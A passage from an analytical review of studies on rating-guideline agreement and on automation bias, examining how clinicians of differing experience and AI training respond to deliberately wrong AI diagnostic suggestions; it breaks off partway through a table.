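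Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, with the majority choosing "hateful" for half of the posts.

| Group | Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
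| Short definition | Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, defined as abuse targeted at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | The same question, with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to ignore personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' κ extends κ to more than two raters. Raters given the one-sentence definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that the raters given the definition fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines produced a large, statistically significant rise in agreement.

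The experiment is good evidence that instructions can cause raters to agree. The groups labelled identical posts in the same order, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better raters. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the short-definition group's prompt also lacked the request to ignore personal feelings. That request alone seems unlikely to have raised agreement from κ = 0.15 to κ = 0.78, but it may have contributed.

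The experiment measured only agreement, but its figures allow a rough comparison with the earlier labels. If the percentages are averages over pairs of raters, a κ of 0.78 with 93.7% agreement implies that about 83% of the prescriptive group's answers were the same label. Majority vote among the earlier annotators had split the posts evenly between the two labels, so the group must have departed from the earlier label in at least a third of its answers. This doesn't make the group wrong, because the earlier annotators had disagreed with one another and had used a different definition. Two sets of raters can each follow their instructions and produce very different data, and the higher κ doesn't show which set is better.

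The contrast with PI-RADS probably reflects the starting point more than expertise. Radiologists moved from one detailed rulebook to a slightly different one, whereas the crowdworkers had almost no guidance before they got their guidelines. The tasks also differ, because a guideline can state whether an insult aimed at a particular group counts as hate speech but can't make two people see the same shade of grey on a scan. One of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments suggests that trained people can gain a lot from a rewrite when the original is vague.

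### Revised guidelines and second attempts

In that experiment, the three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, first classified 100 texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and advice on mixed cases, and classified the same texts again. Agreement, measured by α, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

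The coders wrote the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts. They may have agreed more because they had come to understand each other or had thought about the same passages twice, and no group recoded the texts under the old codebook for comparison. Thirteen language models also classified the texts under both codebooks, which provides a partial check. Agreement with the researchers rose for most of the recent models, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64. The models had no memory of earlier attempts or of the researchers' conversations, so the written rules probably conveyed at least some of the new standard. Some of the rise may still have come from the researchers' labels becoming more consistent. Two small, older models did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because it was more complex.

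The same choice between the two kinds of guideline arises when people rate model outputs as harmful, false or unhelpful, although the texts were not themselves model outputs. A company that wants raters to apply its harm policy needs prescriptive rules, while ratings of helpfulness may be more useful if raters give their honest opinions. Whether a statement is false is usually a matter of fact, so raters' labels can be compared with the truth as well as with each other. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to interpreting higher agreement in this kind of work, though none relabelled the same model outputs under old and revised guidelines.

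Revising answers can raise agreement without new rules. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators answered three kinds of task and then revised their own answers or someone else's. Agreement rose on all three. Part of the rise may have been real improvement through reflection. But people who revise someone else's answer no longer judge independently, so they may also have moved towards what they had just read.

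The effect of feedback is harder to separate from that of the rules, because annotation projects usually combine them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a normal routine in which several people label a trial set, and the team measures their agreement and rewrites the guidelines where the labellers disagree. Annotators who join later practise on items with approved answers and may have to retrain if they do badly. Because the annotators have had new rules, practice and correction, a single before-and-after figure can't show how much each contributed. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts label independently before they discuss anything, which at least preserves a record of what the written rules achieved without discussion.

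The same paper cites an analysis in which 77% of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear scale or a missing edge case. To measure the effect of revising guidelines, a team could randomly give half of its raters the old version and half the new one, with the same outputs and no feedback. Where the question has a factual answer, the team could also check the labels against answers established beforehand.

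### Hard items and merged categories

Teams can also raise agreement by changing which items they count, because disagreement is concentrated in certain items. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues' human coders were most consistent, language models agreed with a given coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, but only 66% when they didn't. A team that dropped contested texts between two rounds would report higher agreement even if its guidelines had not changed.

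Including difficult cases makes a project look worse. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a κ of only 0.55 for people who judged whether prompts to an AI were harmful, but its dataset deliberately includes borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. A κ of 0.55 on such prompts may reflect better guidelines than a κ of 0.75 on obvious ones, so comparing the two numbers would be meaningless.

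Merging categories can also raise agreement without improving judgement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged 25 of a language model's answers. They agreed on whether the model had made a correction in 84% of cases (κ = 0.68). On the original five-level scale, before its levels were merged into yes or no, κ was at most 0.54. The yes-or-no question may well be the right one to ask, but its κ was higher only because it ignored finer distinctions.

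A rule can produce agreement by deciding unclear cases in advance, for example by requiring raters to mark an output as harmless whenever they are unsure. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into one category can increase agreement while making the labels less valid. They propose recording which items are unclear and reporting a range. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are clearly harmful and another 80 are unclear, the harm rate lies between 10% and 18%. Marking every unclear output as harmless would give exactly 10%, possibly with perfect agreement.

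## Clinicians of different experience shown wrong AI suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a scale similar to PI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this scale in *Automation Bias in Mammography* to test how far radiologists with different amounts of experience follow an AI's wrong suggestions.

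### Mammograms with wrong categories

The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that the researchers had set but attributed to an AI. The first ten categories were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
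| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still chose the wrong category for more than half of these mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggested category that was too high, which would mean more false alarms.

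A radiologist who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right on 70% of them. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced ones 64% and the very experienced ones 71%, so only the last group did as well as the supposed AI. If the tool were right 95% of the time and radiologists responded to its right and wrong suggestions as they did here, even the most experienced group would score only about 80%.

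The table can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares different mammograms and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses, not proof of how large the effect is in practice.

In another mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain the errors. These radiologists seem to have spent less time on the evidence, unlike some students in the spacecraft experiments, who opened the right readings but didn't take them in.

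### What experience may supply

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience, not different instructions, so their study doesn't test guidance. It does suggest that guidance would have to make up for a lack of experience. An experienced radiologist can sometimes tell which suggestions are wrong because she has her own idea of the right category. She may also know which kinds of image are easy to misread, and be confident enough to overrule a machine. A new resident can follow a written instruction to look again, but she will still lack those years of practice in reading images.

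The ten correct suggestions at the start may have weakened any caution the radiologists brought. In one of the spacecraft experiments, students who had only been warned also saw the aid handle ten faults correctly before it failed, and most missed the first failure.

In RSNA's account of the mammography study, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a written reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but didn't change their choices.

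### Residents, family doctors and autism specialists

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, controlled for case difficulty by making two versions of every case. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases, described in text without images and accompanied by an AI estimate of cancer risk. One version of each case had a fitting estimate, and the other had an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case. Half of the residents were in their first three years of residency, and the other half were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

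When early-stage residents were shown wrong AI estimates, their accuracy in choosing the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. On malignant cases, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, and some of those mistakes would have delayed treatment in a real clinic.

This is the most encouraging result for experience, but it rests on ten people per group, and the task suited trained readers because a written report already describes what the image shows. A resident who knows the rules can work out the category and see that the estimate doesn't fit. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. Working from text probably helps explain why the advanced residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's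 very experienced radiologists, who had to interpret the images themselves. It is unclear whether the advanced residents did better because of their breast rotation or their extra years. If it was the rotation, teaching could supply some of the protection.

Years of work protected people less in Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In this study, 259 Swedish medical students, trainee family doctors and family doctors diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, as having fluid behind them or as acutely infected. They first went through all the photographs alone, then again in a new order with invented AI probabilities. These favoured the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and a wrong one on three. Accuracy on those three changed as follows:

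| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 points |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | −16 points |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 points |

The most experienced physicians remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell by as many points as anyone's. Hedman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that less experienced physicians were misled more often. They used a different measure, the ratio of correct diagnoses abandoned after wrong advice to correct diagnoses kept. It was 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of experience and 1.2 for those with up to five, so the groups abandoned about 47% and 55% of their correct diagnoses. With three photographs and only 34 physicians in the most experienced group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

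The counts for all participants are more worrying. People corrected 51% of their initial wrong answers when the AI was right (784 of 1,530 cases) and abandoned 54% of their initial right answers when it was wrong (174 of 322). The two rates were similar, so accuracy rose from 64% to 75% largely because most of the advice was good. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 86%.

Without advice, participants were right 41% of the time on the three photographs that later carried wrong suggestions, and 67% of the time on the other 18. Someone who compared only participants' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions would have mistakenly attributed some of that gap to the AI.

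Experience did seem to protect radiologists from false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans, reading each scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the tool flagged something harmless. Without the tool, the three inexperienced readers were certain that 63.3% of these places contained no aneurysm, but with it they were certain about only 23.3%. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% with and without the tool.

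The groups were very small, with three people each, and the experiment tested only resistance to false alarms. Many readers assumed the developers had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it left unmarked. An experienced reader who easily dismisses a false alarm might still make omission errors.

The tool also helped the inexperienced readers most, raising their sensitivity for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, while the other groups were already close to the maximum. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, found a similar pattern. AI assistance raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% among junior residents and from 76.1% to 80.4% among senior residents, but the consultants' rise from 82.3% to 83.9% was not significant. Guidance that made readers distrust all advice could therefore harm novices'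 performance more than experts'.

The most dramatic percentages come from the study with the fewest decisions, 84 in all. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge four real cases each, two of them with software that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67% of the time. Together with the overall accuracy, these percentages imply that trainees got none of four decisions right and trained clinicians got four of six. Trained clinicians also did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones (56.25%), which is much more likely to be noise than a benefit of bad advice.

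### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A reading protocol can specify when the clinician sees the AI's answer. She might see it with the image, or only after recording her own judgement, which she can then revise. When the AI is used as a second reader, she judges first and then uses its answer to check for things she missed. Kim and colleagues used the opposite order, telling all their radiologists to examine the AI's marks before the original images, so their experiment can't show whether a different order would have helped the inexperienced readers.

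Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion is meant to prevent anchoring, which is giving too much weight to whatever one sees first. But it could also anchor clinicians to their own mistakes. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results from earlier experiments with lay people. One found a marginal gain in accuracy from judging first, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice.

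Fogliato and colleagues tested the order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight had to record provisional answers first. These were the results on the findings where the researchers expected the least disagreement between radiologists, and so the most reliable answer key:

| Protocol | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
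|---|---|---|
| AI's answer visible from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own judgement first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose 4 points where the AI was wrong and fell 2 points where it was right, so judging first would raise total accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time. Across all findings, this AI was right 94% of the time. The radiologists scored 91% when they saw its answers immediately and 90% when they judged first. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but nothing suggests that the protocol improved overall accuracy.

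The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's. The protocol therefore protected them from the AI's errors mainly because the AI had very little influence on their answers. It didn't take extra time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately agreed with its flags more often, mostly on findings that were not urgent, perhaps because they looked harder for the urgent ones.

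A more recent trial used a language model instead of an image classifier. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out a diagnosis themselves. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. Physicians who worked out a diagnosis first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82% (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

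The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), and the researchers planted no errors. The trial is therefore better evidence of how physicians use good advice than of whether they catch bad advice. When physicians judged first, they pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that these answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

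People don't always stick to their first judgement. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, then saw the same images with the AI's marks. On the subtle cases, they initially answered "no" 339 times. In 211 of those instances (62%), they said they would order a CT scan after seeing the AI's marks. A likely reason for the contrast with the veterinary radiologists is that a CT scan let the physicians respond to the AI without deciding that it was right and they were wrong. However, every AI output in this study was correct, and the same willingness to act might have led to unnecessary scans if the AI had raised false alarms.

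People in the eardrum study also made a diagnosis before seeing the advice, but when the advice was wrong, they still abandoned more than half of their correct diagnoses. They then gave a fresh answer rather than revising one still in front of them, which may have made changing easier. Details like this could matter as much as whether people judge before or after seeing the advice.

Clinicians may also change an answer for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Those who changed a category sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A protocol that had clinicians record the reason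 for each revision would help supervisors tell these cases apart.

### Keeping a record of the AI's answer

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a different kind of rule, on whether the AI's results are kept. Six radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan after a chest X-ray. They read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with AI results that the researchers had invented. In one session they were told that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, the results would be kept and a box marked any suspicious area. The invented results were the same each time, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. The researchers left out of the analysis one radiologist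 who had doubted the cover story.

| Condition | Unneeded follow-up on the 8 false alarms | No follow-up on the 4 missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The harm from wrong AI results is clear even in this small group, because the same radiologists had read the same X-rays without AI results. The effect of the record is much less certain. Deleting the result significantly reduced false alarms (p = 0.03) but not missed cancers (p = 0.13). With five radiologists, these differences are roughly two decisions out of 40 and one out of 20. The box was associated with fewer missed cancers (p = 0.04), but it always came last, so practice with the same X-rays may have helped.

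Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists think agreeing with the AI is legally safer when the file records the AI's answer. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study similarly said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings even when they doubted them. This complicates Dratsch's suggestion about accountability. Feeling responsible might make a radiologist check more carefully, but a record that could be used against her might make her agree with the AI more often. Deleting the AI's answers could remove that pressure, but a hospital needs them to find out how often the tool is wrong.

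### Guidance and experience in the same experiment

A direct test of whether guidance helps experts and novices differently would be to give it to some members of each group and not others. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this. In the study, 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. In one part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to watch a video about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both, or no video. The videos gave spoken guidance, but they served much the same purpose as a written warning.

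Overall, accuracy was 78% when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between the video groups, or between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography. These separate comparisons don't show whether a video about pitfalls helped less experienced radiologists more than more experienced ones, or the reverse.

The measure of error may also have hidden real effects. The paper reports an average error of 0.05 points on the BI-RADS scale for radiologists with little experience of AI tools and 0.06 for those with much. Yet 36% of all ratings were wrong, each by at least one point, so ratings that were too high and too low must have cancelled out in these averages. The AI's wrong suggestions were split evenly between too high and too low, so a group that followed all of them could have had almost the same average error as a group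 that followed none. If the comparisons of the videos and of mammography experience used the same measure, they could have missed even a large effect.

When these radiologists disagreed with an AI suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, and their overall accuracy of 64% was below the AI's 73%. A video that simply made them disagree more often would probably have lowered their accuracy.

The trials of reading order also don't show whether guidance affects junior and senior clinicians differently. Fogliato and colleagues balanced years of experience between their two groups but didn't analyse its effect. Everett and colleagues got the same result when they included years of experience in their analysis, but this doesn't test whether the better order differs for junior and senior physicians. None of these experiments randomly assigned guidance or a protocol and then reported whether its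 effect depended on experience.

A direct test would need at least four groups, with experts and novices each working with and without the guidance. The quantity of interest is

(E₁ − E₀) − (N₁ − N₀),

where E and N are the accuracy of experts and novices on wrong suggestions, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without guidance. This is harder to measure than the guidance's average effect. Suppose that accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points within each group, similar to the spread in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and that each group has nine people. The standard error would be 4 points for the average effect but 8 points for the difference between experts and novices. Even with 36 radiologists, more than in most of these studies, the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. The researchers would also have to make the same comparison for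 right suggestions, since guidance could lead novices and experts to reject different amounts of good advice.

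## Physicians trained in AI literacy and given wrong chatbot advice

AI literacy courses can cover much more than a warning or a video. They teach people what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to evaluate their output, so they are an obvious way for an employer to meet its duty under Article 4 of the AI Act. A research group at Lahore University of Management Sciences has run three trials with physicians in Pakistan who had taken such courses. Some readers have treated one of these trials as proof that training doesn't work.

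### Errors in half of the cases

Qazi and colleagues ran that trial from 20 June to 15 August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written patient cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and could also open a recommendation for each case from GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22.

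The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to the registry entry in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The researchers chose the errors, so the trial measures how physicians respond to wrong advice, not how often GPT-4o gives it.

For each vignette, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely and up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The registry entry sets out the points:

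| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Each plausible diagnosis | 1 |
| Each correct finding for or against a diagnosis | 1 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable one, 0 for a wrong one |
| Each next step | 1, or 0.5 if partly correct |

The weight on the most likely diagnosis is striking. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best answer only 2 points. With 18 points, the overall score depends heavily on whether the physician ended up with the right diagnosis. This is a defensible choice, since the diagnosis matters most to the patient, but it means that the trial's two outcomes largely measure the same thing. The preprint gives these results:

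| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The fall of 14 points is an average over all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with correct advice, the fall on the other three was about 28 points. It may have been smaller than that, because a physician who noticed one error might have started to reject correct recommendations too.

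About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The planted errors could mislead only physicians who read them, so the fall among those who consulted ChatGPT was probably larger than 28 points. Dividing 28 by 0.7 gives 40 points, but this is a rough estimate because it assumes that the same 70% opened the advice on every vignette. The similar rates also suggest that physicians who received wrong advice did not stop using the tool in large numbers.

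The sample was small, with 22 people per group, slightly fewer than the 25 the researchers had planned. But the whole interval lies well below zero, and even the lower estimate, a loss of 8 points, would be serious. Wrong recommendations almost certainly led these physicians to worse answers than correct ones did.

### What the trial can say about the course

All 44 physicians had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but without an untrained group for comparison, it can't show how much the training helped.

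Qazi and colleagues' result is compatible with the course having helped, made no difference or done harm. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points under the same conditions, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 8, it made the loss larger. Harm is plausible because physicians who have spent 20 hours learning to use a chatbot may consult it more readily.

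The newsletter AI-Rx nevertheless concludes from the trial: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." It argues that training teaches people what to do, while automation bias affects whether they do it. The trial provides no evidence for this, because it didn't measure what the physicians had learned or how they would have done without the course. The argument may still be true, and it would fit the flight-simulator students who remembered that their gauges were accurate and still followed the aid.

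AI-Rx also describes the 14 points as a reduction "from AI exposure" and calls the lower-scoring physicians the AI-assisted group. But both groups could use AI. They differed in whether some of its recommendations contained planted errors, so the trial doesn't show that access to a chatbot made physicians worse.

A hospital can't assume that physicians with a certificate in AI literacy will catch a chatbot's mistakes, even mistakes that a trained doctor should recognise. This matters if the hospital would otherwise rely on the certificate as its safeguard.

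### Wrong information from any source

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations lowered scores by inducing automation bias. But the physicians may have done worse simply because they received wrong information, in which case the lower scores would not be evidence of that bias.

"Automation bias" may be the wrong label for the physicians' lower scores. A physician may also adopt a wrong diagnosis from a colleague's referral letter, and that wouldn't be called automation bias. A lower score also doesn't show that a physician skipped a check. Some may have compared the recommendation with the vignette, looked up the disease and still found the wrong diagnosis convincing. The harm to a patient is just as great even if the label is wrong.

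To settle the matter, researchers could give physicians identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and vary only the stated source. Half of the physicians would read that the text came from ChatGPT and half that it came from an experienced colleague. The quantity of interest is

(R₁ − W₁) − (R₂ − W₂),

where R and W are the scores with right and wrong advice, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for ChatGPT and the colleague. A result near zero would mean that physicians respond to a chatbot's errors as they do to anyone else's. A clearly positive result would mean that they give a chatbot's errors extra weight. The researchers would need to tell both groups that the source had the same record of accuracy, because it's reasonable to trust a better source more. They should also record which references the physicians consulted, since that would show more directly whether advice had replaced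 checking.

If physicians respond the same way to wrong advice from any source, a course may achieve more by having them practise testing a suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings than by teaching them how language models work.

The trial also had no group that worked without advice. Physicians given wrong advice did worse than those given correct advice, but part of that gap may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. For example, a physician who failed a hard case after reading a wrong recommendation might have failed it without any advice.

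Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, came closer to separating the two. Their randomised trial of 111 novice medical students included a control group without explanations. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over the control group, so missing out on good explanations can't account for the harm in this trial. However, novices have much less knowledge than Qazi's physicians had for judging a plausible text, and the trial doesn't show whether a misleading explanation from a teacher would have had the same effect.

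Earlier research had tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a faulty model, in the hope that clinicians who saw what the model had relied on would notice when it was the wrong thing. In a randomised study with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) attached explanations to the output of a systematically biased model. Clinicians' accuracy fell when they used the biased model, and the explanations did not fully make up for the drop, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

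Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when wrong advice came with persuasive explanations, while other participants' accuracy fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, as in several of the imaging studies. The physicians' result conflicts with Qazi's trial in Lahore, possibly because the cases differed. A convincing explanation does little to sway a physician who already knows the answer, and the 22 physicians in Qazi's trial may have been less sure of theirs.

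### What access to a chatbot added

The same group had already tested whether physicians with AI training benefit from a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After the physicians' training, the researchers randomly assigned them to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus a language model. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 completed the study.

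| Condition | Diagnostic reasoning score | Seconds per vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 42.6% | 635 |
| Conventional resources and a language model | 71.4% | 604 |

After adjustment, access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), with no detectable difference in time. This very large effect makes AI-Rx's claims of harm from AI exposure seem even less apt, at least when nobody has tampered with the model's answers.

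Physicians who could consult the language model gained a great deal from its advice, but the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which rewards a full list of supporting and opposing findings, because chatbots produce such lists easily. The rest probably comes from good advice that physicians rejected or never asked for. A course that only taught physicians to be suspicious of the model could widen the gap.

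The paper concludes that its results underline a "critical need for AI education". Like the claim that training is useless, this conclusion lacks a comparison with untrained physicians. Everyone in this trial had received training too, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of access to the model among trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

Comparing the result with older research doesn't show whether the course helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a language model added only 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The gain was larger in Pakistan, but physicians there had far more room to improve. Without the model, they scored an average of 42.6%, compared with a median of 74% in the older trial. The trials also involved different physicians, and either difference could matter more than the course.

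Comparisons between the Lahore trials also require caution. Physicians who received wrong advice on half of their vignettes scored 73.3% overall, compared with 42.6% for physicians without a language model in the access trial. This could mean that even a chatbot with many errors was better than none, but easier vignettes or more generous scoring could also explain the difference. A single trial that gave three groups no advice, correct advice or partly wrong advice would allow a direct comparison.

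### Coloured lights for doubtful advice

In 2026 the group tested whether it could protect trained physicians by adding something to the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Everyone could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

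- A statement of how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. This was the same for every vignette.
- A confidence signal for the particular recommendation, consisting of a percentage and a red, orange or green light.

Three language models produced the confidence signal by rating each recommendation. The registration, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The average of their ratings determined the colour:

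| Light | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | At or above its usual accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

In an invented example, ChatGPT is right 85% of the time and the three models rate a recommendation at 60%, 70% and 80%. Their average, 70%, is below 85%, so the light is red. Even a green light came with the standard warning that AI can be wrong.

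The lights mark the recommendations that deserve a second look, as did the failure descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues attached to doubtful cases, but nobody had to work out the model's weaknesses beforehand to use the lights. The registration specifies that the physicians would read prepared recommendations rather than converse with the chatbot, so anything they had learned about writing prompts could not help them here.

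Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The entry rules required all the physicians to have completed at least 10 hours of training, so a better screen could still improve scores after the course. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the interval runs from almost no gain to one as large as the loss in the 2025 trial.

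The registry still listed a target of 50 participants in March 2026, according to Syfrah. Recruiting more people than planned makes a false positive more likely only if researchers look at the results before deciding to continue. There's no sign that this happened here, but the extra recruitment is still a reason to want a replication, because the lower end of the interval is so close to zero.

### Right and wrong advice in the same average

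The 7.6 points combine vignettes with right and wrong advice, so they don't reveal whether the lights helped physicians reject errors, encouraged them to accept correct recommendations or did some of each. Since half of the recommendations contained errors, many combinations would produce the same average. Their consequences would differ a great deal in a hospital where the chatbot was right 90% of the time:

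| Change where advice was wrong | Change where advice was right | Average in the trial | Average if 90% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
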